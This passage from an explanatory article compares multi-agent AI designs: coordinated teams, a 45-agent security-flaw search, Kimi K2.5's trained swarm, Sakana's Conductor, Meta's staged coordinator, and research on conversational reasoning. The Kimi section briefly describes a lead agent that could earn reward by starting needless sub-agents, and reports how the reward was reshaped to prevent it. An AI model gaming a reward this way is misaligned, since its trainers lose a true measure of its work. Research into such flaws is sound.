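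A second experiment did measure quality. Wu and colleagues designed a team in which a coordinator divides the work among specialists, who mostly communicate through it. They compared this team with MetaGPT and with Claude Code, which they treated as the single-agent alternative, on five applications each:

| Comparison | Required functions completed | Tokens | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated team | 84% | 7,637 | 136 seconds |
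| MetaGPT | 51% | 1,896 | 24 seconds |
| | | | |
| Coordinated team | 85.7% | 7,437 | 215 seconds |
| Claude Code | 82.0% | 7,280 | 160 seconds |

The advantage over MetaGPT is large, but the coordinated team used four times as many tokens. The comparison with Claude Code is fairer because token use was nearly equal. The team completed more than Claude Code on three applications, tied on one and did slightly worse on one. A lead of 3.7 points across only five applications is not enough to show that the team was better. Most of the team's extra time came from a single application, on which it took twice as long.

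### A search in which communication helped

In Anthropic's experiments, the strongest result in favour of a large group came from a search for security flaws. The company gave all 45 agents the same instruction, to find flaws in 15 open-source software projects. The agents could share ideas and review one another's findings on a forum. A separate agent decided which findings were new and valid. For comparison, other agents searched assigned parts of the same projects without communicating.

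With Mythos Preview, the communicating group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, or roughly 102,000 tokens per flaw. The independent agents found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens, or roughly 310,000 tokens per flaw.

But the independent agents had to search the core directories, and about half of the flaws the group found were outside them. Within those directories, the two methods used a similar number of tokens per flaw. Much of the group's apparent efficiency may therefore have come from its freedom to look where flaws were easier to find. A fairer test would give independent agents the same freedom and the same 27 million tokens.

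Communication may still have added something that independent agents lacked, since the group's members built tools and began to specialise in particular kinds of flaw. Together the two methods found 275 flaws, with only 12 in common, so someone who wants to find as many flaws as possible has a reason to use both.

The task also lacked the main difficulties of building a game. If one agent misses a flaw, the others can still find theirs, and two findings rarely conflict. The agents chose where to search, so they did not need a coordinator to divide the work, and the separate agent only judged the results. The experiment is therefore better evidence for sharing discoveries than for putting one agent in charge.

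## Coordination that is learned instead of written by hand

Anthropic's research system once started 50 sub-agents for a simple question, so its engineers wrote rules about how many to use. They could also have trained the lead agent on its results, so that it learned when extra sub-agents help.

Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicted that hand-written roles would disappear as developers trained models to decide how many sub-agents to start, how to divide a task and how to settle conflicts. It compared these roles to the phrase "let's think step by step", which people added to their prompts until better training made it unnecessary. Epoch AI believed that most economically important tasks can be divided into parts that need little shared context, but called the actual proportion an open problem.

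### How to reward a good division of work

Suppose a lead agent plans the trip to Lisbon and Porto many times and divides the work differently each time. Reinforcement learning scores each finished plan and adjusts the lead's weights so that the divisions that led to better plans become more likely, which means nobody has to define a good division in advance.

Learning to coordinate is difficult because the score is for the whole team. The lead may divide the trip sensibly and still fail because the booking module misreads a date, or divide it badly and succeed because the route module does more than its share. If all the agents learn at the same time, each must also adapt to the others as they change.

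Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in January 2026 with downloadable weights, can run what the company calls an agent swarm, in which a lead agent directs sub-agents. Moonshot trained only the lead. According to the technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the sub-agents were frozen copies of earlier versions of the model. The lead received their reports as outside information, like web search results, so any improvement had to come from its own decisions. To save computation, Moonshot began with small sub-agents and switched to larger ones later. The drawback is that frozen sub-agents can't learn to write more useful reports.

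Scoring only the final answer gave the lead too little guidance. It tended to do all the work itself, a failure that Moonshot calls serial collapse. Rewarding it for starting sub-agents created the opposite problem, since it could collect the reward by starting many of them for no good reason. The full reward therefore has three parts:

*r* = *λ*₁ × *r*(parallel) + *λ*₂ × *r*(finish) + *r*(performance)

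The first part rewards starting sub-agents, the second rewards subtasks that the sub-agents complete, and the third rewards the quality of the final result. Suppose each part can be at most 1 and both *λ*s begin at 0.2. A lead that gets the right answer alone receives 1, while one that also starts sub-agents that complete their subtasks can receive 1.4. The first two parts are local rewards, like those in Minsky's example of the shop, and they encourage the lead to try teamwork early in training. Moonshot gradually reduced both *λ*s to zero, so by the end only the final result counted and the two leads would receive the same reward.

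Moonshot also limited the time a team could take, which it measured in critical steps. In each stage of the work, the lead's steps count in full, but only the slowest of the parallel sub-agents counts:

critical steps = sum over all stages of (lead's steps + steps of the slowest sub-agent)

If the lead takes one step to start three sub-agents that take 10, 12 and 30 steps, and one more step to write the answer, the total is 1 + 30 + 1 = 32, since only the slowest sub-agent counts. Dividing the same 52 steps into 17, 17 and 18 reduces the total to 20. A fourth sub-agent helps only if it takes work from the slowest one.

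The training tasks required searching many sources or following several lines of reasoning, and were hard for a single agent to finish within its step limit. The prompts contained no instruction to work in parallel, but the lead's accuracy and its use of parallel sub-agents both increased during training. Because Moonshot chose tasks that favour parallel work, these results don't show how well the lead learned to recognise tasks it should do alone.

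### Kimi K2.5 with and without the swarm

Moonshot compared the swarm with a single Kimi K2.5 agent on three sets of tasks:

| Benchmark | Task | Single agent | Swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | Finding facts that are hard to locate on the web | 60.6 | 78.4 |
| WideSearch | Collecting many items from many sources | 72.7 | 79.0 |
| Moonshot's own benchmark | Large downloads, reading over 100 documents, very long writing | 41.6 | 58.3 |

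Most of the 17.8-point gain on BrowseComp did not require a team. A single agent that discarded its history when it grew too long scored 74.9, which closed 80% of the gap, so the single agent's main problem was probably its full context window. Anthropic had left open whether a single agent that managed its history better could match a team, and on this benchmark one nearly did.

The same problem may explain part of the gain on WideSearch. In that test, Moonshot did not let the single agent clear its record, and counted a task as failed if it outgrew the context window. The third benchmark is weak evidence about ordinary work, because Moonshot designed its tasks to reward splitting the work into parallel parts.

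The swarm's clearest advantage was speed. It reached a given score on WideSearch 3 to 4.5 times as fast as the single agent. As the target score rose from 30% to 70%, the single agent's time roughly quadrupled, while the swarm's stayed low. Kimi also announced that the swarm can use up to 100 sub-agents and 1,500 tool calls, and that it cut running time by 80% in internal tests.

These figures do not show that the swarm saves money. On BrowseComp, each sub-agent could take up to 100 steps, so ten working at once could take 1,000, but the measure of critical steps would count only 100 of them. Moonshot published no comparison of total tokens alongside the swarm's scores. The figures also can't show how much the training contributed, because the number of agents and the amount of computation change together. A better test would compare the same model running the same swarm before and after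 the training.

### A small coordinator for a pool of larger models

All of Kimi's sub-agents came from one model family, so its lead did not have to learn which model was good at what. The Japanese company Sakana AI trained a coordinator with only 7 billion weights, the Conductor, to choose among different models. In *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* (Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues, 2025), the Conductor could assign work to seven models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and several smaller open models.

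For each question, the Conductor writes a plan of up to five steps. Each step contains an instruction, the worker model that should carry it out, and a list of the earlier answers that worker may read. The last worker's answer is the system's answer. For one programming problem, the Conductor asked one worker to devise an efficient method and another to code it.

Because the Conductor writes the complete plan before any worker starts, it is more like a designer who builds a new pipeline for each question than like the coordinator of the Lisbon trip. A later version could call itself, read the result and write a second plan, which raised the average score on three benchmarks from 61.9% to 63.0%.

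Training gave a plan 0 if a program could not read it, 0.5 if it was readable but led to a wrong answer, and 1 if it led to the right answer. The Conductor wrote several plans for each question, and training compared each plan's reward *r* with the rest of its group:

*A* = (*r* − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If four plans earn 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, the average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.35. The best plan has an *A* of about 1.4 and the worst about −1.4, so training makes the best plan more likely and the worst less likely. The researchers kept the workers fixed, as in Kimi's training, so they did not have to divide the credit between the workers and the Conductor. Training needed only 960 problems and 200 rounds.

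The Conductor averaged 77.3% on seven benchmarks, compared with 74.8% for GPT-5, its best single worker, and had the highest score on all seven. Part of its lead came from using the right model for each subject, since sending every question in a benchmark to the worker that did best on that benchmark would have averaged 75.8%. The remaining 1.5 points must come from something else, such as combining workers or choosing between them question by question.

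The Conductor's lead was larger under tighter limits on how much the models could write. On three benchmarks it had not trained on, it averaged 61.9%, against 52.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best single model under those limits. However, the Conductor typically made about three calls to its workers, so it could get more reasoning out of them than one limited answer allowed. In a fairer comparison, Nielsen and colleagues let each single model revise its answer up to five times, and the Conductor still did better on all four benchmarks. They did not include a majority vote among several answers from GPT-5.

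The Conductor learned to adjust the number of steps to the task, usually planning one or two for multiple-choice general-knowledge questions and often three or four for difficult programming problems. A smaller version with 3 billion weights learned to choose the same workers but scored lower, which the researchers attribute to the weaker instructions it wrote for them. Some of the benefit of a trained coordinator may therefore come from better prompts, which could also help a single agent.

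After further training with random selections of workers, the Conductor could also get good results from the open models alone. Under the tighter limits, it beat Claude Sonnet 4 by almost 10% using only these models, although each was much weaker than Claude. This is better evidence for Minsky's argument about variety than most earlier tests of mixed teams, because the coordinator had learned to use the differences between the models. It also agrees with the six-benchmark study's finding that a weak coordinator with strong sub-agents can do better than a strong coordinator with weak sub-agents.

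### Small specialists with their own training

The Conductor's workers are general models with different strengths. Belova and colleagues propose a society of small specialists. Its coordinator would also be a small model, with somewhat broader training, and the system would check the combined answer before showing it to the user.

Their medical example is a question about diabetic kidney disease. Answering it might involve specialists in diabetes, kidneys, the heart and drugs, some of which depend on the others' work. The drug specialist needs information about the patient's kidney function before it can assess whether a medicine is safe. The coordinator must therefore choose both the specialists and the order in which they work.

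This arrangement has three main practical advantages. Only the relevant small models run for each question, which saves energy and could let some of them run on a phone. A hospital can replace one specialist model when medical guidelines change, without retraining the others. And an error in one specialist model need not affect every answer, as a gap in a single large model might.

The proposal also includes a way to train the specialists without relying only on their final answers. It starts from a knowledge graph, a network of facts in which each link is a relation, such as a drug treating a disease. A program turns paths through the graph into questions and can reward a model for following the right links in its reasoning. This makes it easier to assign credit to the steps of one specialist's work, but not to the members of a team.

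Tests of single specialists have been encouraging. A model with 32 billion weights, trained on 24,000 medical reasoning tasks made from such a graph, outperformed larger general models on 3,675 questions in 15 medical fields. Another model, with 14 billion weights, was trained on problems with one to three links and beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on the hardest questions, which required longer chains. These results support narrow training, but they do not yet support the proposed society, because a specialist that answers medical questions well may still give another specialist an incomplete report.

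### The same workers under different direction

A trained coordinator, a new group of workers and extra computation can each improve a team, and most comparisons change several of them at once. *Thinking Before Thinking* (Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues, Meta, September 2026) isolated the effect of the coordinator's direction more closely than most. It compared two coordinators that used the same models and workers and had the same limit on model calls. Both could start workers in parallel, choose which earlier results each worker saw, and decide when to stop.

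The first coordinator, called direct control, reread the full history of the run and chose its next action in a single call. The second kept a short account of the run and stored the complete results separately. It went through four stages before each action:

1. **Assess:** update the account with what the workers have just found.
2. **Propose:** list possible next steps without considering the remaining allowance.
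3. **Evaluate:** choose the step that seems most worth its cost.
4. **Dispatch:** write the workers' instructions and select the earlier results they need.

For example, if a mathematical proof depended on one doubtful step, the second coordinator could send a worker only that part of the proof to check. The coordinator's own calls counted towards the allowance, so planning left fewer calls for the work.

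The staged coordinator scored higher in all 12 comparisons. Each pair below gives direct control first and the staged coordinator second:

| Model | Mathematical proofs | Visual puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | Long reasoning (LongCoT-mini) | Rebuilding programs (ProgramBench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7 / 91.3 | 77.5 / 84.2 | 53.5 / 62.7 | 46.9 / 48.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.3 / 94.6 | 75.8 / 79.2 | 64.7 / 65.1 | 63.7 / 71.5 |
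| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.0 / 80.2 | 77.5 / 80.0 | 65.3 / 66.5 | 65.3 / 67.2 |

Some of these gains are tiny. The 0.4-point gain on LongCoT-mini is two of its 507 questions, and the proof test had only 30 problems. But if the two coordinators were equally good and each comparison were a separate coin toss, a given coordinator would win all 12 only about once in 4,000 tries. The models attempted the same problems, so the results are not fully independent, but luck is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

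Both coordinators could make 1,200 calls on ProgramBench, but direct control with GPT-5.5 stopped after using about 18% of them. The staged coordinator used roughly 89% to 101%, depending on the model; it could exceed 100% because workers could finish a task after the limit. The largest gain on ProgramBench, 7.8 points, therefore came with about five times as many calls.

Deciding whether to continue is part of a coordinator's job, so this still counts as a difference in how the system was directed. The better result did take more calls, but more calls alone were not enough. When direct control with Opus 4.8 went from 376 to 768 calls, its score rose only from 62.7% to 65.3%.

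Planning could lower scores when few calls were allowed. At 400 calls, the staged coordinator with Opus 4.8 scored 56.6%, about six points below direct control. It also did worse on the chess problems in LongCoT-mini, where a sample of the records suggests that repeated checking unsettled correct answers. Minsky had warned of a similar danger with the B-brain.

Dahal and colleagues separated two ways in which a coordinator can help:

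chance of success = chance that some worker finds a correct answer × chance that the coordinator submits it

On the proofs with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the staged coordinator raised the first chance by 20 percentage points. It was also better than the workers at telling correct proofs from incorrect ones. Given one of each, picked at random, the coordinator's assessments ranked the correct proof higher 88% of the time, while the workers' own confidence ratings did so only 55% of the time, barely better than chance. Teams of equals often lack this kind of judgement, which is a good reason to have a coordinator. But the staged coordinator's final choices did not improve with every model.

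With Opus 4.8 on ProgramBench, the simple coordinator (direct control) did about as well as Claude Code, scoring 65.3% against 65.5%. With GPT-5.5, it scored 63.7%, against 58.0% for OpenAI's Codex. The staged coordinator beat both products.

Neither coordinator received special training. People wrote the four stages by hand, and strong 2026 models still did better with them, which is some evidence against Epoch AI's expectation that such structure will soon become unnecessary. The study can't show which part helped, because it changed the stages, the short account and the access to stored results together. A single agent might benefit from the short account alone.

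### Conversation inside one model

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. Developers train such models largely by rewarding correct answers. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) argues that this training leads a single model to simulate a conversation between several points of view. The study, led by the sociologist James Evans, cites Minsky as a forerunner.

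The researchers gave 8,262 problems in mathematics, science, logic and other subjects to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to four ordinary models. A separate language model then looked for four kinds of behaviour in the written reasoning:

- **Question and answer:** the text asks something and then answers it.
- **Change of perspective:** it moves to a different idea, assumption or approach.
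- **Conflict:** it objects to or corrects something it said earlier.
- **Reconciliation:** it combines the conflicting ideas.

All four behaviours were much more common in the reasoning models. After the researchers allowed for the length of the text, DeepSeek-R1 was about 35 percentage points more likely to ask and answer a question than DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model built from the same base, and 21 points more likely to change perspective. QwQ-32B differed from its ordinary counterpart by 29 to 46 points across the four. DeepSeek-R1 also showed more of these behaviours on harder problems.

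To test whether conversation improves reasoning, the researchers altered the internal activity of a smaller model with 8 billion weights that had learned from DeepSeek-R1. Another program had separated this activity into 32,768 features, each of which tends to respond to a particular kind of text. The researchers chose a feature that responds to expressions of surprise in conversation, such as "Oh!", and strengthened it at every token.

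The task was Countdown, an arithmetic game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The model solved 27.1% of 1,024 such problems normally, 54.8% when the researchers strengthened the feature, and 23.8% when they pushed it in the opposite direction. All four conversational behaviours rose and fell with the feature.

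The last set of experiments used reinforcement learning to train a model with 3 billion weights on Countdown. Nine tenths of the reward depended on a correct answer and the rest on the right format, with no reward for conversation. Over 250 steps, accuracy rose from almost zero to about 58%. Questions and conflicts became more frequent throughout, while changes of perspective increased until about step 160 and then declined. Reconciliation hardly increased. By step 120, the model used "we" and wrote "Again no luck" before trying another approach.

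Before this training, Kim and colleagues also gave some models example conversations between several characters, and gave others ordinary reasoning in one voice, with the same problems and correct answers. At step 40 of the training, the first group solved about 38% of problems and the second 28%. With a different small model, the figures at step 150 were 40% and 18%. Preparation with arithmetic conversations also made a model faster at learning to detect false political headlines.

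### Other explanations for the gain

Part of the study's conclusion is built into its four labels. The study counts "Wait, that can't be right" as a conflict of perspectives and "What if...? Then..." as question and answer, but one person thinking alone might write both. Much of what it counts as conversation could also be called checking, reconsidering or trying something else.

A language model assigned the labels, and the researchers checked its work. Its counts of the four behaviours agreed fairly well with a human rater's, with scores of 0.63 to 0.86 out of 1. It was also good at telling how many people had spoken in 1,196 human debates, and when there were two, it assigned the words to the right speaker 82% of the time. But every debate had at least two speakers, so the test doesn't show whether the model would correctly find only one author in the notes of a person who keeps changing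 their mind.

The comparison between kinds of model has a similar limitation. The LessWrong post *a closer look at the societies of thought paper* points out that ordinary models don't normally write out their reasoning, so the researchers had to instruct them to do it. The gap may therefore partly reflect practice in writing long chains of thought. DeepSeek-R1's training also changed much besides its conversational style, so the comparison can't show which change made it more accurate.

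The steering experiment is stronger evidence because the researchers intervened directly, but it may show the value of surprise more than the value of conversation. Strengthening the selected feature raised accuracy by almost 28 points over the normal score, while strengthening a randomly chosen conversational feature raised it only about 4 points more than strengthening a random non-conversational one. In Countdown, a model that writes "Oh!" may go back and try another combination, as the game requires. The steered model did check its results and abandon failed attempts more often.

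The researchers estimate that only about a fifth of the improvement came through these and similar habits, which would leave most of it to more direct effects. That estimate depends on how well the judge counted the habits and on the assumed causal chain. Suppressing the feature also greatly reduced the conversational behaviours but lowered the score by only 3.3 points. If conversation were essential to the model's normal reasoning, the drop would probably be larger.

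The training experiments leave a similar doubt, because checking and backtracking increased along with conversation, and any of the three could have caused the higher accuracy. The prepared conversations may also have contained more false starts and corrections than the single-voice examples. A fairer comparison would use a monologue and a conversation with the same attempts and checks, differing only in whether one character or several wrote them. A model without any preparation eventually reached about the same accuracy as the one that had studied conversations, so the preparation mainly sped up learning.

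### Voices and separate parts

Even if conversation does improve reasoning, the voices in a text may not be separate parts of a mind. The same network generates every voice, with access to the whole conversation so far. Most of Minsky's agents were too simple to use language and had little access to one another's work. In Minsky's terms, an inner conversation would be a product of a society of such agents rather than the society itself.

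When the researchers strengthened the surprise feature, the model's reasoning activated about 316 more features related to personality and 391 more related to fields of expertise, which is some evidence of a change inside the network. But a network may activate a finance feature just because it is writing about finance. To show that a voice is a separate mechanism, researchers would need to find the part of the network responsible for it and show that the other voices still work when that part is disabled. Kim and colleagues leave open whether the model simulates a group or a single mind that imagines one.

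Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), two of whom worked on the study, later drew a bolder conclusion in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*. They argue that intelligence has always grown through social organisation, and that more powerful AI will come from richer societies of people and agents instead of one enormous mind. They write that the conversational structure "causally accounts for the models' accuracy advantage on hard reasoning tasks". The steering experiment used a small model and an arithmetic game, so it does not establish this for DeepSeek-R1 on graduate-level science. They also propose, but do not test, a system in which a voice facing a difficult subproblem could start its own society, which would dissolve once it had solved the problem.

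A reasoning model can already propose an idea, object to it and try another, whether or not these voices form a real society. This covers much of the work that ChatDev and the debate systems gave to separate agents in 2023. Adding a critic that is a copy of the same model, with the same information, should therefore help less than it once did. This fits the finding that one agent can often play every role in a team without losing much accuracy.

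Inner voices can't replace Kimi's sub-agents. They share one context window, so they don't leave more room for a long search, and they take turns in one text, so they don't save time. They can also use only the information the agent has already gathered. An agent planning the trip to Porto can debate the Sunday train in several voices, but the debate can't take the cancellation into account until the agent opens the timetable.
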